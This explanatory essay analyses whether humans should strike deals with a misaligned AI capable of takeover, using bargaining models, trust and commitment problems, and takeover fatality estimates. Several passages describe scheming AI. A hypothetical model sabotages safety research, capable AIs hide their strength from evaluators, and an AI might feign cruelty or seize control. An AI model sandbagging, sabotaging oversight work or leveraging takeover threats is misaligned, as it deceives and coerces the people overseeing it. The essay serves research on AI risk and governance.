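# Would humans accept giving most future resources to a misaligned AI?

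## What a deal with a possibly dominant AI would ask of humans

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals conflict with those of the humans it affects. It need not be malicious. In the field's standard example, developers try to build a helpful assistant, but training leaves it with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It then competes with people who want the same metal, land and energy for other purposes. Such a system might one day try to seize control by force or subversion. If it would probably succeed, it is called a takeover-capable AI.

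Some researchers propose preventing a takeover attempt by offering the AI a settlement, an agreement that divides future resources or control between humans and the AI without a fight. A weak AI might accept a small share, but one capable of takeover can compare any offer with winning everything, and might refuse anything less than most of what humanity could ever own. No one has observed such a negotiation, so claims about how humans would respond rest on theory and on evidence from other settings, such as polls, bargaining experiments and wars.

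### Why anyone would pay a misaligned AI

The argument for offering a misaligned AI a deal is that it otherwise has little to gain by cooperating, since developers who discover that a model has goals of its own will normally retrain it or shut it down. As Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have developed this argument into a proposal to give AI systems basic private-law rights, like those that let companies own property and sign contracts (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). They argue that trade creates immense value over the long run, while violence destroys it. They admit that such rights are no panacea and identify many ways catastrophic conflict could still break out.

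In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more specific plan in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and mostly behaves well while it waits for a chance to act on them. Their story begins in March 2028 at an AI company whose model, CoCo-Q, would like to dominate the future but knows it has no reasonable chance of overpowering the company, let alone humanity. So it does most of its work as asked but subtly sabotages some safety research, where people struggle to check the results. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a far more capable successor that is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. The researchers think a deal with CoCo-Q could have averted the deployment.

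Under the deal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would sit in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI kept its word. In exchange, the AI would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging the research and report the security holes it knows about. The AI, called CoCo-Q, has reason to accept because its other options are bad. Redwood Research defines an "early" misaligned AI as one with no more than about a 1 percent chance of coming out of the AI transition with significant control of the future. Such a model should expect a newer one to replace it before long, and the newer one may have quite different goals, in which case the older model would gain nothing from its successor gaining control.

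Whether an AI can want anything is an open question, but the plan may not have to answer it. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AI systems need only act as if they can make deals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic have tried this with real money. They gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it disliked, in some versions together with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, and tested whether it would then stop lying to them. When they offered a deal, the model took it more than 75 percent of the time, and they paid out. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So an offer can change what a model does, but the experiment doesn't show what an AI capable of taking over would accept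 in exchange for not doing so, because Claude 3 Opus didn't have that option to give up.

### Why the price rises with power

Redwood Research excluded powerful systems at the outset, because an AI that has a good chance of takeover, and whose appetite grows with the amount at stake, will ignore the offer and attempt takeover. To change its mind, humans might have to promise "a substantial fraction of control over the future", plus something extra to offset the AI's doubt that they will deliver. The glossary entry *Dealmaking (AI)* also assumes that the AI lacks a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, agrees that it is hard to sway an AI with rewards if it is too dominant, and adds that the reward has to be large enough to move the AI and still be worth giving.

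Suppose a woman selling her house has a firm bid of $300,000 from a neighbour. Negotiators call that bid her BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. It makes $300,000 her reservation point, the worst terms she would accept before preferring no agreement. A buyer who could get a similar house down the road for $340,000 won't pay more than that for hers. Any price between the two suits both of them, and the $40,000 gap is the bargaining range.

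If the neighbour now raises the bid to $360,000, the range turns negative. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* explains that there will then be no settlement unless someone's reservation point moves. The house hasn't changed, but the seller has a better alternative, and Sebenius's *BATNAs in Negotiation* (2016) notes that a more attractive walkaway option often increases bargaining power.

A misaligned AI could attempt a takeover instead of accepting a deal. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill work out how this affects what humans would have to offer. If an AI values twice the resources exactly twice as much, and gives itself a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, then it values an attempt as much as owning half the universe for certain. Humans would therefore have to offer it more than half.

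The share humans would have to offer rises further if the AI doubts they will keep their promise. If a failed takeover and a broken promise are both worth nothing to the AI, then cooperation is worth *q* × *s* and attempting a takeover is worth *p*, where *p* is the AI's estimate of the chance that its takeover would succeed, *q* is its estimate of the chance that humans would keep their promise, and *s* is the share on offer. The AI therefore accepts only if *s* is greater than *p*/*q*. With *p* at 50 percent and *q* at 51 percent, humans would have to offer about 98 percent of everything. If *p* is greater than *q*, the AI would reject even an offer of everything.

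Things look very different for an AI with diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources is worth less to it than the one before. Such an AI might take $40 for sure over a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Thornley and MacAskill want companies to train AI systems to be like this, and in their running example the value that the AI places on wealth of *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). That curve climbs steeply over the first few hundred dollars and then goes almost flat, never passing 1, so a galaxy adds next to nothing to a modest bank balance. With the same odds of 50 and 51 percent, about $394 buys the AI's cooperation, which they convert into a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. The same two rules give these prices at other odds (dollar sums go up to the next whole dollar):

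| Chance the AI gives its own takeover | Chance it gives humans of paying | Share needed if twice as much is twice as good | Payment needed if returns diminish as in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 2% | $2 |
| 10% | 51% | 20% | $22 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | $394 |
| 50% | 95% | 53% | $75 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | $295 |
| 99% | 95% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

An AI with a 99 percent chance of winning by force and a 95 percent chance of being paid under a deal would choose to fight even if it wanted only a few hundred dollars, because force is the surer way to get them. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method fails for systems this powerful, and hope instead for deals with earlier, less confident ones. In less extreme cases, how much an AI wants matters at least as much as how powerful it is. Redwood Research also thinks that deals with easily satisfied AIs could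 work even once those AIs have a substantial chance of takeover. The hard case is an AI that would probably win and would always want more. Carlsmith suspects that finding a reward that is both enough for such an AI and worth giving could be a serious barrier.

Humans also have a reservation point, the least they would accept in a settlement. If they care only about outcomes, it falls as they become more likely to lose a fight, while the AI's rises. A range of deals acceptable to both sides can therefore exist even when the AI is very likely to win, but every deal in that range would leave humans only a very small share of resources.

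Researchers disagree about whether humans and an AI would reach such a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard model of war as failed bargaining and argues that two causes of failure are especially likely between AI and humans: poor information about the other side's strength, and the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans and can either trade with them or steal from them, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that catastrophe is not inevitable. But an AI that prefers trade to theft may still demand very unfavorable terms, which people might not be willing to accept.

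### What a settlement could give away

Humans could lose control or resources in a deal. Redwood Research writes about control over the future (who decides what happens), while Thornley and MacAskill write about the universe's resources (energy, matter and space). A deal would also affect security, meaning whether humans survive and keep surviving.

An AI could run every factory, court and army and pay each person an income that would count as a fortune today. People would travel, raise children and live to 120, but neither they nor their grandchildren could change a single law. Writers on the subject call this permanent disempowerment, meaning that humans survive, perhaps comfortably, but never regain a say over most of the future.

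A treaty could leave humans the Earth, freeze their energy use at today's level, and give the AI the rest of the solar system and every star beyond it. The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so humans would keep almost none of the total resources. They would be poor compared with what they might have had, but they would still hold elections and run their own courts and schools, though they would govern only on Earth.

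One person might sign the treaty without much regret but go to war to prevent the comfortable arrangement, while another might do the opposite. Neither would learn what they most wanted to know from a percentage of the universe alone.

Neither case settles whether the humans are safe. An AI that pays everyone could stop paying, and one that promised to leave the Earth alone could take it later. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a misaligned AI with half the universe's resources might soon be able to seize more, in which case humans who thought they were giving up only resources would also have given up their security.

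### Giving way and handing over

People might also gladly give control of society to an AI they judge trustworthy, which would be a handover. In a concession, they give way to a misaligned AI because they fear what it will do otherwise. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether people would make the same choice if the AI could not take control by force. The small payment to CoCo-Q is neither, since humans keep control and buy a service.

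A handover and a concession could have identical written terms, but people's views on one are weak evidence of their views on the other. Someone could let a benevolent AI run the economy without agreeing to surrender it to a hostile one, and a person who rejects handover on principle might still concede to avoid extinction. The two are harder to distinguish when a misaligned AI hides its goals and talks people into a handover, because they then believe they are choosing freely.

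Even for plain concessions, "would humans accept?" combines several questions. Suppose three siblings have inherited the house from the earlier example, and a property company that could probably force a sale through the courts offers them a fraction of its value. Whether the siblings would take the money is a matter of psychology. Whether they should take it depends on their odds in court and on what the house means to them. Whether the eldest has the right to sign for the other two does not depend on how good the price is.

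People negotiating with an AI might accept terms they should refuse, or reject out of anger terms that would save their lives. The first negotiators could well be the staff of a single company, because they run the system. By signing a deal, they would claim to bind billions of people whom nobody had consulted, along with everyone not yet born.

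## The smallest share worth accepting if only outcomes count

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting, yet wars still happen. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out this puzzle in a simple bargaining model, which Goldstein borrowed for his argument about AI and humanity. With a small change, the model also gives the smallest share that humans who care only about outcomes should accept from an AI that would probably beat them.

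### War as a gamble with an entry fee

In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so neither should accept less than that. Both do better than fighting under any split that gives each at least $31. Such splits exist because fighting would cost the players $40 in total.

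Let *p* be an AI's chance of winning a conflict with humans, and let *a* and *c* be the harm that fighting would do to the AI and to humans, each as a fraction of the value of everything at stake. If each side values twice the resources twice as much, the AI will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and humans will let it have any share below *p* + *c*, so the bargaining range lies between those two numbers. With *p* at 90 percent, *a* at 2 percent and *c* at 5 percent, the AI could get 88 to 95 percent, which leaves humans 5 to 12 percent.

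Fearon proved that a range of splits both sides prefer to war also exists when returns diminish. One such split gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Anyone who doesn't enjoy gambling likes a sure tenth of the prize at least as much as a one-in-ten chance of all of it, and a peaceful division also avoids the losses of war. Both sides therefore prefer that split to fighting, even if neither is generous.

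Goldstein instead measures the fraction of the contested resources that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20 percent and the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, the AI can expect 72 percent from fighting and humans can expect 8 percent, so a deal could give humans anywhere from 8 to 28 percent. He applies the model only to AIs of roughly human-level power. A vastly stronger AI might lose almost nothing by fighting, and would then have little reason to offer humans more than they could expect to get from a war.

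### The human minimum

Fearon gives the loser of a war a score of zero. Humans who lost to an AI might all die, but they might also live on in comfort without power, so the human version needs a separate term for defeat. Write *u*(*s*) for the value that humans place on a share *s* of future resources, on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and everything is worth 1, and write *v* for the value of losing. Humans should accept the share *s* when

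*u*(*s*) ≥ (1 − *p*)*u*(1) + *pv* − *c*

The right-hand side is the value of fighting, which equals the chance of winning times the value of winning, plus the chance of losing times the value of losing, minus the damage from the fight.

In the simplest case, humans value each additional galaxy equally, so *u*(*s*) is just *s*. Losing means extinction, with *v* at zero, and fighting causes no other losses. If the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, the formula reduces to *s* ≥ 0.1, so humans should accept any offer of at least 10 percent. That minimum rises to 50 percent at even odds and falls to 1 percent if the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same rule to rival states, which should divide what they are fighting over roughly in proportion to their strength.

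Under the model, it is worth giving up most of the future's resources whenever the AI is more likely than not to win. This holds even for people who want as much of the future as they can get, since a 10 percent chance of everything is worth no more to them than a guaranteed 10 percent.

The harm a war would do lowers the minimum share. Suppose a war that humans won would ruin half of what they had fought for. With a 10 percent chance of winning, the expected harm, *c*, is 0.05, so the minimum share is 5 percent. Losing adds nothing to *c* here, because extinction already counts as zero. If *c* rose above 0.1, for instance because the war itself would involve terrible suffering, humans should prefer even an offer of nothing to a fight.

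If war would destroy nothing and the AI too values twice the resources twice as much, 10 percent is also the most it would concede, so the bargaining range is a single point. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* describes this as a zero-sum game with no opportunities for trade, because whatever one side gains the other loses. A deal can leave both sides better off only if war would be destructive or at least one side has diminishing returns to resources.

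### When a sliver is worth almost as much as everything

Many people would not trade a secure, pleasant life on one planet for a one-in-ten chance of owning every star. One function that represents this preference is *u*(*s*) = *s*/(*s* + *k*), where *s* is the share of future resources and *k* is one millionth. A millionth of the future is then worth 0.5, nine millionths are worth 0.9, and the remaining 99.9991 percent adds only about 0.1.

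If the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning and defeat is worth nothing, humans need an offer whose value is at least 0.1. Solving *s*/(*s* + *k*) = 0.1 gives *s* = *k*/9, or about one part in nine million. The same share of Earth's land would be about 17 square kilometres. Someone with these values would rather have that share for certain than a 10 percent chance of everything. If the AI's chance of winning is 50 percent, the minimum is about one part in a million, and at 99 percent it is about one part in 99 million.

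Less extreme curves give answers in between. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the United States and China, each with an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, or 1 percent of the total. If humans had the same values and only a 10 percent chance of winning, the least they should accept would be about 2.5 units, or 0.025 percent.

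At the same odds, the minimum is 10 percent for someone who values all resources equally, 0.025 percent for someone who counts in orders of magnitude, and about 0.00001 percent for someone on the steep curve. The highest minimum is about 900,000 times the lowest, whereas raising the AI's odds from 50 to 99 percent cuts the minimum by a factor of 50 in the first case and about 99 in the last. Disagreement about what humans should accept may therefore depend much less on the AI's strength than on how much people want the far reaches of the universe. Whether a small share could hold most of what people value is a question for moral philosophy, and the formula takes the answer as an input.

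Steeply diminishing returns also leave a wide range of possible deals. An AI that wants everything and loses nothing by fighting would concede up to 10 percent, while humans with steeply diminishing returns would accept as little as one part in nine million. To predict where in such a range a deal will land, Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses John Nash's rule, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the two sides are equally strong bargainers, the rule gives humans in this example about one part in 3,000. Humans would be very satisfied with that share, which is worth 0.997 on their scale, but the AI would own over 99.9 percent of everything.

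An AI that bargains harder could push the human share down towards the minimum, so the minimum may be close to what humans are actually offered.

Accepting the minimum can also leave people much poorer than they were before AI existed. In Mohseni's model, humans start out owning everything, and AI then makes resources more productive. If each unit becomes 100 times as productive, humans need only 1 percent to be as well off as before. But if failing to agree would leave them with a tenth of their former welfare, they should accept anything above about 0.065 percent, even though at that minimum they would be right to wish that nobody had built the AI.

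### What losing would mean

If a victorious AI would kill everyone, *v* is zero and the minimums above stand. If it would leave humans a comfortable remnant, refusing a deal is less dangerous. Suppose that remnant is worth 0.5, which on the steep curve is the value of owning a millionth of everything. If the AI still has a 90 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.1 for the chance that humans win plus 0.45 for the chance that they lose and are spared. An offer must therefore be worth at least 0.55, which raises the minimum about elevenfold, from one part in nine million to a still tiny 1.2 parts in a million.

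| AI's chance of winning | Minimum if all resources count equally and defeat is worth 0 | Minimum on the steep curve if defeat is worth 0 | Minimum on the steep curve if defeat is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 part in 1 million | 3 parts in 1 million |
| 90% | 10% | 1 part in 9 million | 1.2 parts in 1 million |
| 99% | 1% | 1 part in 99 million | 1.02 parts in 1 million |

Humans have more reason to refuse an AI's terms if it would leave them something after winning a war, because they have no reason to accept less than that in a deal. Similarly, a debtor who would lose everything in court should accept almost any settlement, but if the law protects her house, she has less to fear from a trial and no reason to give up the house in a settlement. In the last column of the table, the minimum share therefore never falls below one part in a million, however strong the AI becomes.

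*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes a similar effect among states racing to build advanced AI. In its model, being overpowered by a rival state is as bad as nuclear war or disempowerment by a misaligned AI. In practice, states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AIs. Losing the race is therefore less bad than the model assumes, which makes it somewhat more tempting to break an agreement and race.

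The AI's mercy matters much less to people who value every resource equally. They value a millionth of the future at only a millionth of the whole, so expecting to keep that much after a defeat raises the smallest share they would accept from 10 percent to 10.00009 percent.

Cruelty by the AI lowers the smallest share worth accepting. If defeat would be worse than extinction, *v* is negative, and when the chance of defeat is 90 percent, any value below about −0.11 means that humans should accept any offer, even of nothing. An AI that wants to concede little therefore has a reason to appear cruel, regardless of how it would act after winning.

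Researchers disagree about how a victorious AI would treat people. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the AI would have reason to kill everyone, partly because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. Killing them would probably be easier than guarding against another one. On this view, *v* is close to zero.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt is less pessimistic. He expects that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them as a byproduct of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But protecting them would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so an AI that cared even slightly about human survival might protect them. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living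 people on average, with around a 25 percent chance of extinction.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that even a selfish AI would take only part of what humans produce if it expected to keep taking from them for a long time. Like a prudent autocrat, it would gain more by keeping them productive. The argument requires a patient AI and humans who make something it wants. An AI that could produce everything by itself with fewer resources would have no such reason to hold back.

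Because *v* is an average over everything that might follow a defeat, it combines these possibilities into one number. With a 25 percent chance of extinction and a 75 percent chance of survival worth 0.5, *v* is 0.375. At 90 percent odds on the steep curve, the minimum is then about 0.8 parts in a million, seven times what it would be if extinction were certain. This calculation overstates the value of defeat because it leaves out the people who would die in takeovers that stop short of extinction. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about the pattern of deaths. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back. The pattern affects the minimum only if it changes *v*.

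How well humans would fare after a takeover also affects how much they should give up to prevent an attempt. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers sincerely offering an AI half of all future resources. After allowing for doubts about whether humans would honor it, such an offer might dissuade an AI from an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success. But a successful takeover might well leave humans at least a small utopia, so the offer might prevent only a 5 percent chance of most people dying. The post's author is hesitant about giving up so much for that.

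There is still room for a deal if the AI is merciful. If it would leave humans a millionth of everything after winning, humans would get slightly more than 10 percent on average from a war. Both sides should prefer a guaranteed division at that level to the gamble, for the same reason as in Fearon's proof. Mercy raises the lowest offer that humans should accept, but on the steep curve that offer is still far below the 10 percent the AI would be willing to concede.

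### Assumptions behind the numbers

Fearon's proof requires that neither side likes to gamble. Some people might consider anything short of a controlling share nearly worthless. If doubling their share made it four times as valuable, so that *u*(*s*) = *s*², they should reject anything below about 32 percent against an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning. An AI that lost nothing by fighting would never concede more than 10 percent, so no deal would be better than war for both sides. Fearon compares leaders with such tastes to compulsive gamblers and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. But he was writing about leaders who wanted to keep territory and power, and a person who cares mainly about who has the final say over the future could reasonably value shares this way.

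The formula also treats humanity as one agent with one set of values. Fearon makes the same simplification for states, although he thinks it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Humans facing an AI would differ in both what they wanted and what they stood to lose. If half of them valued all resources equally and the other half were on the steep curve, an offer of 1 percent from an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning would be far below the first group's minimum but well above the second's. An average of the two minimums would not represent either group. Some people might also have more bargaining power than others. Mohseni finds that a small group controlling something the AI needs, such as chips, could stay better off than before AI long after everyone else had become worse off.

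Another assumption is that the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon thinks they usually can, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. They could also take turns. A quarrel over who should take the Spanish throne helped start the Franco-Prussian War in 1870, and in principle the rival princes could have alternated, though the idea would have been politically absurd. Where taking turns won't work, the sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might then decide to fight anyway, which is why Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

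Humans on the steep curve are easy to satisfy only because resources can be divided, which lets the AI give them a tiny share. If only one side could hold the prize, as with final control over every army, the AI could not offer a share. Humans would then need at least a 10 percent chance in the lottery, the same as people who valued all resources equally. So an AI that could get their consent to losing the stars by offering almost nothing might have to offer far more for their consent to losing control.

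The formula also assumes that both sides accept the same value of *p*. If humans believed they had even odds of winning and valued all resources equally, they would demand half, while an AI that believed it had a 90 percent chance of winning would offer little more than a tenth. The formula also treats *s* as the share humans keep, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the AI breaks its promise.

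## Doubts about the odds and about the AI's promise

On the previous section's figures, humans who value all resources equally should accept any share above 10 percent from an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning. If the AI would lose 2 percent of everything at stake by fighting, it will concede up to 12 percent. That leaves room for a deal between 10 and 12 percent, but only if humans believe the 90 percent figure and expect the AI to keep its promise.

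### Disagreement about who would win

Humans can rate the AI's chances lower than the AI does and still reach a deal, but only if the gap is no bigger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 2 points in this example.

Goldstein thinks humans and AI are unusually likely to differ widely in their estimates of who would win a war, because AI capabilities are so hard to measure. Developers test models on benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice exams, and there is no obvious way to turn an exam score into a chance of winning a war. There has also been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Such a war might take place largely on computer networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to a data center. Developers have little insight into how a model will pursue its goals, and a model that behaves predictably in tests may surprise them in a new setting.

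Uncertainty alone doesn't have to prevent a deal, since two equally unsure sides might still agree on the odds of winning. But Goldstein points out that AIs and humans may analyze the same evidence differently, and that both have a reason to bluff. He also expects humans to be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be full agents, and leaders who share that view may put their chance of victory at 100 percent and see no one to bargain with.

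The effect of overconfidence depends on what people want. On the steep curve from the previous section, a millionth of all resources is worth half as much as everything. People with those values should take the AI's 12 percent even if they think humans have a 99 percent chance of winning. They should refuse only if they are more than 99.999 percent sure that humans would win, as a leader who regards the AI as a mere tool might be.

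Mohseni shows why an AI that really could win might prefer to hide its strength rather than prove it. In this model, humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Such an AI gains by appearing weaker as long as it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance that evaluators don't notice. If it values continuing at 100 and evaluators catch 30 percent of such deceptions, it gains as long as hiding loses it less than 70. If highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide, including those that share human goals. Evaluators then learn nothing about capability from tests, and hiding is no evidence of misalignment.

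Once the AI was too strong to halt, it could stop pretending, but it would still have trouble proving its strength. Claiming to be strong would prove nothing, because a weak AI could make the same claim. If the AI showed that it could break into a military network, people would repair the network. If it shut down a country's power grid, it might start the war it was trying to avoid.

The AI may also misjudge how much humans will accept. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the choice facing a state that doesn't know its opponent's minimum. A larger offer is more likely to secure peace but leaves the state with less. Suppose the AI thinks humans are equally likely to accept 5 percent or to insist on at least 11. If it offers 11, it gets peace and keeps 89 percent. If it offers 5, it has an even chance of keeping 95 percent and an even chance of a war worth 88 percent to it,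 which averages 91.5. The AI therefore does better on average with the low offer, even though that offer leads to war half the time.

Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how models work internally, and war games involving AI. These could narrow the disagreement about the odds. However, Powell argues that learning more can make war more likely, if a state discovers that it would rather fight its opponent than accommodate it. Humans might decide that they would rather fight an AI whose promises they could not trust, even if they accepted that it would probably win.

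### How much trust a deal needs

Humans can discount the AI's promise just as an AI would discount theirs. Let *q* now be the chance that the AI keeps its promise, and suppose humans get nothing if it doesn't. People who value all resources equally then need a share of at least 0.10/*q*, since fighting is worth 10 percent to them. If the AI will concede at most 12 percent, a deal is possible only if *q* is at least 0.83.

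| Chance that the AI keeps its promise | Minimum if all resources count equally | Minimum on the steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1 part in 9 million |
| 83% | 12% | 1 part in 7 million |
| 50% | 20% | 1 part in 4 million |
| 20% | 50% | 1 part in 1 million |
| 10% | everything | everything |
| 5% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

People on the steep curve could sign a deal with an AI they mostly distrusted, because even a tiny share would make up for a large risk of betrayal. But neither group should sign if the AI is less likely to keep its promise than humans are to win a war. This holds even if the AI would be merciful after winning, as long as it would be equally merciful after breaking a deal. The rule would change only if the fighting itself caused additional harm.

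A single value of *q* also leaves out how long the promise has to last. If the AI has a 1 percent chance of breaking it each year, the promise has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. People who mainly want safety for themselves and their children might reasonably accept those odds, but those who want humans to settle other galaxies should not, unless they expect the yearly risk to fall.

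### Why growing power undermines a promise

Powell explains how a promise can fail even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90 percent chance next year, and a war in either year would destroy a fifth of all future resources. If humans fight now, they can expect 40 percent of the total, which is half of the 80 percent that would survive. If they wait, the AI can expect 72 percent from a war, which is 90 percent of what would survive, so it won't accept a deal that leaves humans more than 28 percent.

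Both sides would prefer a lasting even split to a war this year, but next year the AI would have no reason to honor the split. Giving humans everything produced in the meantime would not make up for this, because one year is a tiny part of a long future. Humans who care only about outcomes should therefore fight now.

In Powell's general condition, war follows when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, what the AI can expect from war rises by 32 points, from 40 to 72, while peace saves only 20. If its chance of winning rose to only 70 percent, the increase would be 16 points and a deal would be possible.

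An AI with a 90 percent chance of winning has less room to improve its odds, but a rise to certainty still matters if it would lose little by fighting. In the example that opened this section, the AI would lose 2 percent in a war. Once sure of winning, it would concede at most 2 percent, so humans who expected this should prefer to fight now, with a 10 percent chance of winning. If a war at either time would destroy a tenth of everything, humans would do better to wait. But waiting also gives the AI time to find ways of fighting with smaller losses, and an AI that could win without any losses would have no reason to concede anything.

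Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts in power. Developers make models more capable by adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up progress. Rapid change also gives the weakening side less time to build strength or find allies, which makes it more likely to attack. Before an AI becomes capable of takeover, humans may have a milder option than attacking. In Mohseni's model, they can halt the transition to more capable AI and keep their current terms, and they do so whenever the later deal would leave them worse off. Halting may hurt both sides, because they might have agreed on a deal both preferred if the AI could have committed to it.

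Concessions can also shift power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states divide territory, and holding more of it makes a state stronger. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker one keeps giving way because doing so is never worse for it than war. The weaker state could give up a great deal this way.

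However, the states may fight over a mountain pass, because a small piece of land can bring a large military advantage. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, war is certain only if controlling the pass raises a state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

Humans might similarly let an AI have a few more data centers every year but refuse to give up a working off-switch. Goldstein thinks compromise would be unusually difficult on both off-switches and an AI's right to improve itself. For example, allowing an AI to improve itself to a limited extent would also allow a limited shift in power.

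### Ways to make the promise believable

One remedy is to bargain over the sources of power as well as over resources. Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) shows that shifts in power never lead to war if states can do this and have complete information. States create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs to reassure their rivals. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on computing power or self-improvement, and Goldstein recommends capping capabilities. But inspectors who could see tanks in a demilitarized zone might not notice that an AI had found a better way to use its existing chips.

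*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI. If they were very confident that it would gain and abuse such an advantage, making its restraint credible might take significant policy effort and technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, more modest reassurance could be enough to stop them from starting a preventive war. Humans negotiating with an AI they knew was misaligned and likely to win would be closer to the first case.

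AIs might be better than states at making credible promises. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests that AIs negotiating with each other could make commitments that humans can't. For example, an AI might retrain itself to have a different goal, then let the other side verify the change with tools that examine its inner workings. Humans could accept such a promise only if they trusted their tools to work on an AI that might be better at deceiving them than they were at checking it.

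Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that courts can't enforce an AI's promise not to seize control. If the AI broke it, no working courts would be left to hear the case. They propose giving AIs a stake in peace through many small contracts that courts can enforce, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. In their illustration, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends the game, while each trade is worth 3 to both sides. After 1,667 trades, the AI has gained more than it would have by attacking. The plan works only if the AI is patient. If it valued each trade 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of trades would be worth only 300 to it.

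Even when both sides would gain more from trade, a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant AIs contract and property rights early, as a sacrifice that signals their intent to cooperate. They would attach duties to these rights, such as bans on investing in weapons or political influence and on self-improvement without human oversight. They also want humans to keep some way to make war more damaging. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would an automatic system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

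Salib and Goldstein designed the proposal for moderately powerful AIs. They accept that it would not restrain an AI that could win with trivial losses and had no use for human work, but they think only an extraordinarily powerful AI would fit that description. Even an AI that was better than humans at every task might gain by leaving them the less valuable work. Mohseni objects that these gains disappear once AI no longer depends on humans. Only another AI, or a constraint inside the AI itself, could then enforce a law protecting people, so people would again have to rely on an AI's values. On this view, AI rights might help humans avoid bargaining with a dominant AI, but they would not guarantee that such an AI kept a deal.

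*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that AIs would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from each other. That reason could still apply after human labor ends, but a single dominant AI would not need the protection, and a group of AIs might agree to protect one another and leave humans out.

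*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that rivalry between AIs also helps humans, because an AI that takes too much drives people to a competitor. If there is no competitor, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, so it has a reason to pay for them in advance. Like the comparison with a prudent autocrat, both arguments depend on humans making something the AI wants.

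### Refusing to discourage low offers

People might also refuse a deal that would leave them better off, because a reputation for refusing could bring them better offers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who knows that the other player will accept any offer has no reason to offer more than the smallest possible amount.

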